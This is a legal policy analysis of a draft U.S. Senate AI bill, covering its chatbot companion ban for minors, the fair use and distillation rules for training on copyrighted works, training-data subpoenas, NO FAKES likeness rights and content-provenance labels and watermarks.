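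The companion ban faces a similar problem. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not shown that the games caused harm and partly because some parents didn't object to them. Opponents could make both arguments against Title V. The government would reply that a companion chatbot talks with the child, adapts to the child and can exploit the child's attachment, which no video game of that period could do. It could also argue that a chatbot's output is not protected speech, which courts have not settled.

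EFF objects that the GUARD Act treats a seven-year-old and a 17-year-old alike and replaces parental guidance with a government rule. EFF's *The GUARD Act Isn't Targeting Dangerous AI* (2026) adds that companies might avoid building an age-check system by blocking minors from routine services, such as a chatbot that fixes problems with an online order. Title V exempts some chatbots limited to a narrow subject, but a company would have to be sure that its chatbot could not go beyond that subject.

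Senator Josh Hawley, who wrote the GUARD Act, called it a "targeted, tailored effort to protect our kids", according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. Hawley said that it doesn't ban all chatbots and that companies could still offer minors suitable products for learning and leisure. He is right about the text, but companies would have to be able to tell which products are companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee version also declares that protecting children from companions is "a compelling governmental interest". The phrase comes from the strictest constitutional test, which also requires a law to be narrowly tailored, and Congress can't meet that requirement just by saying so in the bill.

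The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, prefers parental controls. Its August report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026), criticizes age verification and blanket bans as ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy, and recommends transparency, targeted safeguards, and help for parents. Parental controls avoid many of the constitutional problems, but they do little when parents don't know what their children are using. The March draft makes poor use of both approaches for chatbots, because Title IV requires parental tools but probably doesn't cover stand-alone chatbots, while Title V covers chatbots but doesn't require parental tools.

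### Progress of the two bills in Congress

Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal first introduced KOSA in 2022. On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed it 91 to 3, together with a bill on children's privacy. Republicans Rand Paul of Kentucky and Mike Lee of Utah and Democrat Ron Wyden of Oregon voted against it. A House committee approved an amended version that September, but it went no further, and the sponsors had to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

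In June 2026 the House passed its own package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package left out the duty of care senators consider essential. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the package "toothless". On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA with its duty of care, which sent it to the full Senate. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) notes that the two chambers would still have to settle their differences.

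The August package would also address the gap in parental tools by making AI companies offer "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026). In June, Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced another proposal, the SAFE KIDS Act (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). It would set federal rules on chatbots, child safety and privacy.

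Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. Blackburn later joined its sponsors, as did Lee, despite his vote against KOSA. More than 400 parents wrote to the Judiciary Committee in support of the bill. The committee approved it on 30 April 2026, by a vote of 22 to 0 according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version the same day.

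The March draft does not reflect the committee's later changes to the bill. The committee's definition of an AI companion covers only chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, for example through persistent signs of affection for the user. A general assistant that occasionally comforts a student would be more likely to escape the ban, though EFF still considers the definition unclear in borderline cases. The committee version also accepts more ways to prove age, including financial records and age-verified app store accounts, and raises the maximum civil penalty to $250,000. Blackburn could fix several of Title V's problems by replacing its text with the committee's, but every chatbot user would still face an age check.

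## Copyright and the training of AI models

Titles XIII and XV concern writers, musicians and other creators. Developers train AI models on huge collections of books, articles, songs and pictures, often without permission. Whether that is legal depends mainly on fair use, and American courts had not settled the question by late 2026. Title XV would settle it against the developers. Title XIII would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work.

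### The four factors

Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to copy a work, adapt it and distribute copies. Fair use is an exception that Reed Smith, a law firm, compares to a safety valve. It lets a reviewer quote a novel, for example, without asking the novelist. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, courts weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original
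2. The nature of the work, since copying facts is easier to justify than copying fiction
3. How much of the work the user copied
4. The effect on the market for the work

In AI training, some of these factors favor fair use and others weigh against it. Developers copy whole works, many of them creative, and usually do it for profit. But the public never sees those copies, and the finished model's output is mostly different from them. Arguments in court have therefore mostly been about the first and fourth factors.

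### Rulings and settlements by late 2026

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in June 2025 on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the chatbot Claude on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had not produced enough evidence that its models harmed the market for their books.

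Both companies won on training, so PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) is misleading when it describes these rulings as opposites. The judges disagreed about the fourth fair-use factor. Chhabria thought large numbers of AI-written books could hurt sales of human-written ones even if none of them copied a sentence, an argument known as market dilution. Alsup compared that complaint to objecting when schools teach children to write well. Each decision also depended on the evidence in its own case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out. The US Copyright Office similarly concluded in May 2025 that some kinds of training may be fair use and others may not.

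Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the deal in July 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the settlement pays about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. Because Alsup had already found the training itself lawful, the payment compensates owners for piracy and is poor evidence of what a license to train on a book is worth.

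The first appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use came on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had built an AI search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and took thousands of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the Third Circuit that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's. The trial judge had found that the second and third fair use factors, the nature of the work and the amount used, favored Ross, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler, but purpose and market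 effect outweighed them.

Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, thinks the court's fair use analysis should worry defendants in generative AI cases (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance, a writers' group that favors fair use, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The ruling probably helps newspapers more than novelists, since a chatbot that answers questions about the news competes more directly with a newspaper than with any one novel. Unlike generative AI, Ross's tool wrote nothing new and only retrieved passages from court opinions. The judges stressed that difference, but lawyers expect other litigants to test the reasoning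 on generative AI almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The next big decision was pending in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein was hearing combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others. In September the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. Record companies, publishers and the actors' union backed the plaintiffs, while library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and technology companies backed the defendants. The Wikimedia Foundation supported neither side. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation argued that training was probably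 fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably was not.

The Justice Department sided with OpenAI, telling Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Trump administration was therefore arguing in court against one of the central provisions of Blackburn's draft. It had already advised Congress to leave the copyright question to judges.

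### Training without permission

Section 1501 of the draft U.S. Senate bill would add a subsection on AI to section 107 of the Copyright Act. The subsection's main clause provides that "unauthorized reproduction, copying, or computational processing of copyrighted works" to train, fine-tune, develop or create AI "shall not constitute fair use". Courts would no longer weigh the four fair use factors in such cases. A developer that copied a book without permission would need another defense, such as that it took only facts, which copyright does not protect.

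The clause removes a defense but does not itself make training illegal. A copyright owner would still have to prove that the developer did something copyright law reserves to the owner, such as copying the work. Nearly all training involves copying, so most owners could prove this.

The clause would remove the fair use defense for much more than chatbots. The subsection's heading mentions "commercial use", but the clause has no exception for noncommercial work, so it would apply to a university lab as well as to OpenAI. It also uses the Act's general definition of AI, which includes systems that only predict or classify. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that a plagiarism checker could store students' essays under fair use. If a similar service trained its detection software on essays, the draft would take that defense away. A clause limited to generative AI, as in Title XIII, could still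 have protected authors from competing AI-written books.

If the owner registered a work in time, US law lets a court award $750 to $30,000 for its infringement, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Rijo reports that the publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works. If each work qualified for a separate award, the minimum total would be $8.1 billion. Latham & Watkins advises that developers would have to show authorization for all their training material and keep thorough records of where it came from.

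The draft does not define "unauthorized", which could weaken its protection for some of the people it is meant to cover. A writer who posts short stories on a website may have accepted terms that let the site license the stories to others. If those terms cover AI training, the site can authorize it even if the writer never read them. The December outline required "explicit consent", which would have been harder to obtain through a clause the writer might not notice.

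### Models made from other models

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. For example, the developer might have a large model answer a million questions, then use the answers to train a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Without a special rule, someone could unlawfully train a large model on books, distill a smaller one from it, and sell the smaller one without having copied any books to train it.

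Section 1501 would close this route with a presumption. The law would treat any AI made "in whole or in part through inference, distillation, or similar processes" as incorporating copyrighted material, unless its developer proves one of two things by clear and convincing evidence:

- The developer built it exclusively with authorized materials.
- It neither contains nor can reproduce any copyrighted expression from the source model's training data.

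Proof by clear and convincing evidence requires showing that something is highly probable, a stricter standard than the one claimants must meet under Title VII. The burden would also fall on the developer instead of the person suing.

Either exception would be difficult to prove. The first could require the developer to know what another company trained on, which companies often keep secret. The second requires the developer to prove a negative about every work in a collection it may never have seen. Read literally, the second exception would also exclude a model that can reproduce a licensed newspaper article, since the article is still "copyrighted expression" even though its owner agreed to the use.

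The presumption covers more models than its wording first suggests, because it applies to any model made "in part" with AI-generated text, which developers of all sizes now mix into their training data. It does not apply to a model trained only on pirated books, without using another model. The developer of that model would have no fair use defense, but the copyright owner would have to prove that the model contained her work. A small company that distilled a model in good faith could therefore face a heavier burden of proof on that point than the company that copied the books.

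### What "derives from" could mean

Under the last clause of section 1501, AI infringes copyright if it generates content that "reproduces or derives from copyrighted works". The Foundation for American Innovation considers this a dramatic departure from existing law. Courts now ask whether a new work is substantially similar to protected parts of an old one. The foundation points out that the draft never defines "derives from", and that every output of a language model derives in some sense from its training data, as does anything a person writes after reading books. It concludes that the clause would make virtually every major AI model illegal.

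That is a possible reading, but a court would have good reasons to reject it. The Copyright Act already defines a "derivative work" as one "based upon" earlier works, which is about as broad as "derives from", but courts have required that the new work take protected expression. In *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), a playwright claimed that the film *E.T.* was derived from her musical, and a federal appeals court dismissed as frivolous her argument that she did not need to show substantial similarity. The draft also leaves in place the rule that copyright does not protect ideas, facts or methods.

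The rest of Title XV supports the same reading. If every output infringed, letting the developer of a distilled model show that the model can't reproduce protected expression would serve little purpose. Section 1502, which deals separately with derivative works made by AI, would also be largely redundant. Finally, the Supreme Court has treated fair use and the freedom to reuse ideas as the features that keep copyright compatible with free speech, so judges would try to avoid a reading that abolished both for a whole technology.

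The one decent argument for the broad reading is that section 1502 uses the established term "derivative work" while section 1501 uses "derives from", and courts usually assume that different words in the same law have different meanings. Courts are still more likely to adopt the narrow reading, but a company deciding whether to release a model could not be sure of that, and the first cases might take years. Blackburn could remove most of the risk by replacing "derives from" with "is substantially similar to protected expression in".

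The sentence has two other gaps. It omits the word "unauthorized", so taken literally, it would make a newspaper's own chatbot infringe by quoting the newspaper. Courts would surely read in an exception for uses the owner permits. The sentence also doesn't mention fair use, and courts are less certain to read that in. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a book report, and it quotes two lines of the novel. The training clause doesn't apply to that quotation, and the existing fair use rule would remain in the same section. The student could rely on that rule, but the publisher would argue that the newer, more specific sentence overrides it.

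### Derivative works made by AI

Under Section 1502, any derivative work that AI generates without the copyright owner's permission would be infringing and ineligible for copyright. A person who had an AI translate a bestseller without permission could not lawfully sell the translation or stop others from copying it. That person could not escape liability by arguing that no human wrote the translation.

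Most of this is already law. Unauthorized translations infringe now, and an adapter can't claim copyright in any part of a work that uses someone else's material unlawfully. Section 1502 would go further by denying protection to the whole infringing derivative work. It would also bar anyone from using its provisions to register a larger work that contains infringing AI material. If one AI-generated page of a 400-page novel adapted another author's scene, the novelist would normally keep copyright in the rest under current law. The draft probably wouldn't change that, but an opponent could argue that it makes the whole book an infringing derivative work.

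Parody may be in more danger. In 1994, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about an unauthorized rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman" that a commercial parody can be fair use. A comedian who made a similar parody with an AI tool would also lack permission, and section 1502 contains no exception for fair use. A judge might well protect the comedian on free speech grounds, but putting the exception in the text would be safer.

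### Subpoenas for training records

An author who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book may need the developer's records to know whether she has a case, but she normally can't demand them until she has sued. Title XIII, the TRAIN Act, would let her get them before suing.

A copyright holder would file a proposed subpoena with the clerk of any federal district court, together with a sworn declaration of a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer trained a generative model on their work. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena. No judge reviews it at that stage. The developer must then promptly hand over copies of the holder's works that it used, or records that identify them "with certainty". The holder may ask only about works they probably own or control, may use the copies or records only to protect their rights, and must keep them confidential.

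If the developer fails to comply, a court would presume that it copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. Under current law, the developer could still argue that its copying was fair use, but Title XV would remove that defense. Together, the two titles could give an author who only suspects copying a strong infringement claim, even if she never sees the training data.

The Foundation for American Innovation expects Title XIII's subpoenas to be abused. It notes that an existing copyright law allows subpoenas without a lawsuit, but only to identify an anonymous infringer, and that critics have documented the use of those subpoenas for harassment. Title XIII would reach a company's confidential training records based on a belief that copyright owners certify for themselves. This requirement is weak because a "subjective" belief has to be sincere but not reasonable. A judge could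 penalize a request made in bad faith, but insincerity is hard to prove.

A subpoena would cover only the owner's own works, so a rival could not use one to obtain a full list of a company's training data. That answers part of this objection, but the number of requests is the bigger worry. Anyone who has written a blog post owns a copyright, so a popular model could attract millions of requests. A large company could build a search tool to answer them, while a volunteer project might have to choose between answering and accepting the presumption.

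Title XIII also doesn't require developers to keep records. A company that deleted its training data before a subpoena arrived could say it had nothing to disclose, and the draft doesn't specify whether that counts as a failure to comply. The published training records in the December outline would have avoided this problem.

### A novelist and a small model

Suppose that after the draft becomes law, a large AI company trains a model on millions of books without permission. A startup then distills a smaller model from that one. A reader tells a novelist that the smaller model can continue the opening scene of her fantasy novel, using her invented place names and several sentences almost identical to hers. She registered her copyright years earlier.

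The novelist sends the startup a subpoena. The startup never had her book, only the large model's answers. If some of those answers repeat passages from the novel, the startup must disclose them. Otherwise it can truthfully reply that it holds no copy, and she needs to send a second subpoena to the company that developed the large model. That second subpoena produces a record of her novel in the training data.

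Her claim against the AI company is now simple, because the company copied her book without permission and has no fair use defense. She could ask for her actual losses or a sum within the statutory range, along with a court order against further copying.

The startup would have to overcome the presumption. It might argue that it used only authorized materials, because the AI company's license allowed customers to distill its model. The novelist would answer that only copyright owners can authorize the use of their books. She has the better argument, since otherwise the AI company could give away rights it never had. The startup can't use the second exception either, because the reader has already shown that the model reproduces the novelist's sentences.

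The draft would treat the small model as "incorporating" her novel, but it doesn't declare the model infringing, so she would still have to argue that anyone who distributes the model distributes a copy of her work. She could also sue over the output, whose near-identical sentences would be strong evidence under almost any reading of "derives from".

With evidence this good, she barely needs the presumption. It matters more if the small model only writes in her style, which copyright doesn't protect. She could still invoke the presumption, and the startup would have to prove that nothing from the large model's training data survived in the small model. If it failed, she might win against a model that contained none of her sentences. A court could avoid this by requiring the startup to prove only that nothing from her novel survived, but the draft refers to any copyrighted expression, not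 just the claimant's.

### Consent, payment and the missing license

Authors and publishers have a straightforward case for Title XV. Companies copied their work in full and used it to build valuable products, which they now sell and which can compete with the originals. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that news organizations told Stein the technology companies imagine a world in which they can freely copy entire articles. Under fair use, an owner who objects can only sue and wait for a judge to weigh the factors. Title XV would make developers ask first, which would give writers a chance to refuse and some bargaining power over the price.

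Technology companies answer that a model analyzes works and does not republish them. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from their trade group CCIA, describes the OpenAI litigation as the latest and most important opportunity to resolve the dispute. Some creators support the companies. Hendrix lists the Authors Alliance, the writer Kevin Kelly and the musician Trevor Lawrence Jr. on OpenAI's side. A ban on unlicensed training might also move the copying abroad. US copyright law generally doesn't cover copying done entirely in other countries, and Japan allows much of the copying needed for AI training. A developer could train a model there and sell access to Americans. US copyright holders could then sue only over the model's output or over whatever the model itself contained.

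Much of the dispute is about whether licensing is practical. The Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency CAA told Stein that it is. That is plausible for a large company dealing with a few big publishers, but less so for a startup that needs hundreds of thousands of books from owners it may not be able to find. Owners could solve this by licensing as a group, as songwriters do for radio, but competitors who jointly set a price risk breaking antitrust law.

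The outline that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published in December would have protected groups of copyright owners from automatic antitrust liability if they registered and accepted oversight. The groups would have had to offer works to AI developers on nondiscriminatory terms, with arbitration to settle the price, and any owner could have withdrawn and negotiated alone. The March draft drops this collective licensing plan but makes licenses far more necessary, which favors companies that can afford to negotiate thousands of separate deals. Restoring the plan would strengthen the authors' case more than any change to the wording of section 1501.

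### What happened to personal data

The March draft dropped a right to sue over personal data, which would have covered identifying details, biometrics, location and browsing history. People could have sought statutory and punitive damages, and companies could not have forced them into arbitration.

Copyright owners could instead sue under existing copyright law, without facing a fair use defense, and Title XIV adds a separate claim for works that carry origin labels. The bill offers no such substitute for personal data. If a company trained a model on a woman's posts in a cancer support forum, she might have a claim as the author of the posts, unless the forum's terms gave permission. If it trained on her location history and her searches for oncologists, she would have no claim under Title XV because she didn't write them, though this may well be the greater intrusion.

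### Models already trained

Title XV would take effect on the Act's default date, 180 days after enactment. Like Title VII, it does not clearly state that it applies to past conduct, so OpenAI's earlier copying would probably remain subject to the old four-factor test.

Copyright owners could point out that the heading of section 1501 describes the section as a "clarification". They would argue that if Congress is only explaining what fair use always meant, the explanation applies to past training as well. A heading is weak evidence for such an expensive result. AI companies could even use the amendment to argue that the old law sometimes treated training as fair use, since otherwise Congress would not have needed to exclude it.

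Companies could still be liable for older models. The clause on output applies whenever AI generates the content, so an answer generated after the starting date could infringe even if the model was trained in 2024. Fine-tuning an older model on stored books would involve new copying. The distillation clause covers "any AI created" through distillation, with no cutoff date, so an owner could try to use it against a company that continued to distribute an older distilled model. Developers can filter a model's answers, but they can't reliably remove one book from a trained model without retraining it. A cautious company with legally doubtful data would retrain on licensed works during the 180 days, but that is very little time to negotiate the licenses.

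## Rights in voice and likeness, and labels on AI-made content

Copyright protects a singer's recordings but not the sound of her voice. If a company copies her albums to train a model, Title XV would help the owner of the recordings sue. If the model then produces a new song in her voice, the song may contain nothing from her recordings, but Title XII, the NO FAKES Act, would give her a claim over the voice itself. Title XIV deals with origin labels on digital content.

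### How the right differs from copyright and defamation

Copyright belongs to whoever created a work or acquired the rights to it. The copyright in a portrait usually belongs to the photographer, not the person pictured. US copyright in a sound recording doesn't cover imitations, however close, if the imitator records new sounds.

Defamation law protects reputation. The victim must prove a harmful false statement of fact, so she generally has no claim over a fake video that flatters her or one that viewers recognize as fake. No one can sue over the defamation of a person who has already died.

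A person can enforce a right in their likeness without showing that anyone copied a work or told a damaging lie. Many states already recognize such a right, often called the right of publicity. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over a car commercial in which another singer had imitated her. Title XII would give everyone, famous or not, a federal right against computer-made imitations, but not against human impersonators.

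### What the right covers and how long it lasts

Section 1202 of the draft U.S. Senate bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers performances the person never gave and real performances whose "fundamental character" has been materially altered. For example, changing an actor's words so that he endorses a casino would qualify, but brightening the picture would not. Sampling, remixing and remastering authorized by the copyright holder are excluded.

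People could license the right to their likeness but could not sell it while they live. A license could last up to 10 years and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For someone under 18, the limit would be five years, a court would have to approve the license, and it would end when the person turned 18. These rules would not apply to licenses governed by a union agreement that addresses replicas. The limits should stop a new performer from signing away her voice forever, but a company could keep using a replica it made under a license after the license expired, if the use fit the original terms.

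After a person's death, the right would pass to the heirs for 10 years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they had actively used the voice or likeness in public during the previous two years and filed a notice with the Copyright Office. A star's estate could meet these conditions for decades, but most families would lose the right after 10 years.

### Who would be liable

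Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, describes the separate NO FAKES bill as covering those who "produce or distribute" an unauthorized replica. The text of both that bill and Title XII is narrower. Liability begins when a person or company makes the replica available to the public, so someone who makes a replica and keeps it private violates neither.

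Title XII would also apply to anyone who distributes a tool that is designed mainly to imitate specific people without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. It would cover an app that offers a named singer's cloned voice, but the maker of a general image generator would not be liable just because a customer used it to fake an actor's likeness.

Most defendants would be liable only if they knew that the material was an unauthorized replica or deliberately avoided finding out. An online service would be liable only if it had received a formal notice or a court order, or had deliberately avoided receiving one. Labeling the replica as AI-generated or unauthorized would not be a defense.

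| Who published the replica | Fixed damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the removal rules | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

A successful claimant would receive either the fixed amount or actual losses plus the defendant's profits, whichever is greater. At $5,000 per display, a platform that ignored the rules would reach the $750,000 maximum after showing one video 150 times. A court could add punitive damages for willful violations.

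### Notice and removal

After a valid notice, a platform could avoid liability by removing the replica as soon as "technically and practically feasible" and notifying both sides. Sites that mainly host user uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the replica's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file. The fingerprint would have to be precise enough to avoid false matches, so it could miss edited copies. Title XII would require no other monitoring.

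A user would have little recourse if a platform removed her video under Title XII. Under existing copyright law, she can send the platform a counter-notice, and the platform normally restores the video unless the complainant sues. Title XII has no counter-notice, so she would have to sue the complainant within 14 days of learning about the removal, and even then the platform could choose not to restore the video.

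A complainant who sends a false notice, or who fails to review in good faith whether the material is a digital replica, would owe a penalty of at least $25,000. The required review doesn't cover whether the replica is satire or news, though many honest disputes would be about that.

### A new song in a dead singer's voice

Suppose a singer died six years before the draft became law. A fan uses a general music generator to make her voice perform a song she never recorded, then posts it as an "AI tribute". The song is a digital replica, and her heirs would still control the right to her voice for about four more years. The fan knows he has no permission, and labeling the song as AI-made doesn't protect him. He would owe at least $5,000, and he might separately need a license from the songwriter's publisher.

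The heirs could sue, and so could a record company with an exclusive license to distribute her recordings. The company behind the music generator would not be liable unless it promoted the product for unauthorized imitations of her. The platform would not be liable if it removed the song after a notice. If another fan generated a different song in her voice, its fingerprint would not match the first song's, and the heirs would need to send another notice.

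But the estate of a singer who died long ago, such as Elvis Presley, would probably have no claim under Title XII. Presley died in 1977, so his first 10-year period would have ended in 1987, before anyone could have renewed a federal right. Yet Tennessee's ELVIS Act was one of Blackburn's main reasons for opposing the moratorium on state laws.

### A satirical video of a senator

Suppose a comedian posts a realistic video in which a senator thanks lobbyists for writing his speeches. The video is a digital replica, but Title XII exempts uses "consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". It also exempts relevant uses in news, public affairs and sports coverage, most documentary and biographical uses, and fleeting appearances. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

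The comedian would have a strong defense in court. The biographical exemption generally doesn't apply if viewers would mistake the replica for an authentic recording, but the satire exemption has no such condition. Judges would probably also read the satire exemption in light of a 1988 Supreme Court decision that protected a crude magazine parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell. The draft doesn't define "bona fide" satire, so the senator could still argue that a video nobody recognizes as a joke doesn't qualify.

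The comedian's bigger problem is time. If the senator's staff send a notice 10 days before an election, the platform may remove the video at once. The comedian could sue and eventually win, but only after the election.

### Free speech and excessive removal

Opponents of the NO FAKES bill expect it to lead to frequent removal of lawful content. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade group, oppose the bill. NetChoice's Amy Bos called the bill's penalties a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove such content.

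The RIAA, the record companies' association, calls the bill "measured" and "vetted". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supports it. Performers have good reason to want fakes removed quickly, because a fake endorsement can reach millions before a court hears the case. Blackburn denies that the bill threatens free speech and presents it as a tool against online scams.

The exemptions are broad enough to answer much of the objection about what a court would punish, but they do less to stop platforms from removing lawful material. A platform that wrongly removes satire owes the comedian nothing under Title XII, while one that wrongly leaves up an unlawful replica could owe $25,000 even if it generally followed the rules. The draft limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica, but not if it reasonably believed a replica was satire.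 Applying the same limit when a platform reasonably believed an exemption applied would give platforms a reason to resist weak complaints.

### The NO FAKES Act in 2026

The NO FAKES Act, which is part of the March draft, has appeared four times in about three years, starting with a discussion draft in 2023 (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*). Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the latest version with Blackburn on 20 May 2026, two months after the March draft. It had eight Senate sponsors from each party, and the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. S&P Global (2026) describes its supporters as a coalition of Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms.

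The committee's text, printed in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), fixes several problems in Title XII:

- **Counter-notices:** Users could dispute a removal without suing. A platform that chose to restore the material would have to wait at least 14 days, and would have to remove it again if the complainant sued.
- **Exemptions:** Complainants would have to consider in good faith whether the material is satire, news or another exempt use.
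- **Libraries and schools:** Nonprofit libraries, archives and noncommercial activities of accredited nonprofit schools would be exempt from liability.
- **Long-dead performers:** Heirs could register the rights of someone who died more than 10 years before enactment if they showed recent public use. Elvis Presley's estate could then keep the right until 2047 at the latest.

Filing a counter-notice is still difficult. The user must sign it in person before a notary, give an address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform then sends a copy to the complainant, so an anonymous satirist would have to reveal her identity to the politician she mocked. The committee also kept the limited protection for platforms that misjudge an exemption.

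On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he worried that it might affect satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz's objection blocked the request, but the Senate could still hold an ordinary vote later.

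### What Title XIV would require of labels

Title XIV promotes "content provenance information", machine-readable data about a digital file's origin and history. The best-known standard, C2PA, attaches a cryptographically signed record that can show which camera or program made a picture and how someone edited it. A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself, such as slight changes to an image's pixels. NIST, the federal standards institute, would work with industry on voluntary standards for provenance information, watermarking and detecting AI-made content.

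Starting two years after enactment, the draft would require companies that offer tools mainly for creating AI content to let users label that content as AI-made. If a user accepts the label, the company would have to take reasonable steps to make it hard to remove, but a scammer would decline it. A similar duty would cover tools for making or substantially changing creative works, including photo editors and, if the text is read literally, word processors.

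The rules on removing labels are stricter for large platforms. An ordinary person would break the law only by knowingly removing or altering a label to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. A platform with at least $50 million in annual revenue, or 25 million monthly users for three months of the past year, could break it by doing so for any purpose other than security research. For example, if a protest photographer's label contained her name, the platform could not lawfully remove it to protect her, even at her request.

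Title XIV would also bar anyone from knowingly using a labeled work for a commercial purpose to train AI or generate AI content, unless the owner gave "express, informed consent" and the user complied with the owner's terms, including any payment. The ban would also cover a work if the developer should have known that someone had unlawfully removed its label. It has no exception for fair use, so it could restrict a commercial AI parody of a labeled photograph even if Congress dropped Title XV.

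The FTC and the states could enforce Title XIV, and owners of labeled works could sue over removal of the labels or unauthorized training on the works. Owners could recover their losses and legal fees, but Title XIV sets no fixed damages, so a photographer with one picture in a training set might struggle to prove a loss larger than a small license fee. Someone deceived by a deepfake whose label had been removed would have no claim under Title XIV unless they owned the labeled work.

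### How well labels survive editing

Social media platforms routinely strip signed provenance records when users upload files, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security research. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. The ban on stripping these records could therefore make a large practical difference, and platforms would have to change their software before the Act's default starting date.

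Watermarks survive ordinary editing better. The same survey lists a success rate above 99% for Google's SynthID-Image after common edits, and above 90% for another system, Stable Signature, after cropping removes 90% of the picture. Text is harder to watermark. One common method is fragile under paraphrasing, and Google's text watermark needs long passages to work well.

Deliberate attacks can defeat many watermarks. Fahad Shamshad and colleagues reported in 2025 that their winning entry in a watermark removal contest erased 95.7% of the marks with little effect on image quality. UnMarker, an attack that Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner presented the same year, cut detection rates for the more resistant watermarks they tested to at most 43%. AI editing tools that rebuild a picture can also destroy its watermark, even when the user doesn't intend to remove it. For that reason, *When Denoising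 Becomes Unsigning* (2026) advises against treating a missing watermark as proof that an image never had one.

A label can also be present but misleading. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), researchers attached signed records to 500 watermarked images, describing the images as edited by humans. Software that checked only the signature could accept the false description. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that a valid record does not prove that the content is true. It recommends combining records with watermarks, which can help recover a record that a platform has removed. NIST could include that combination in its standards, but it would mainly help people who want others to know where their work came from.

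## Political neutrality: bias audits and government purchasing

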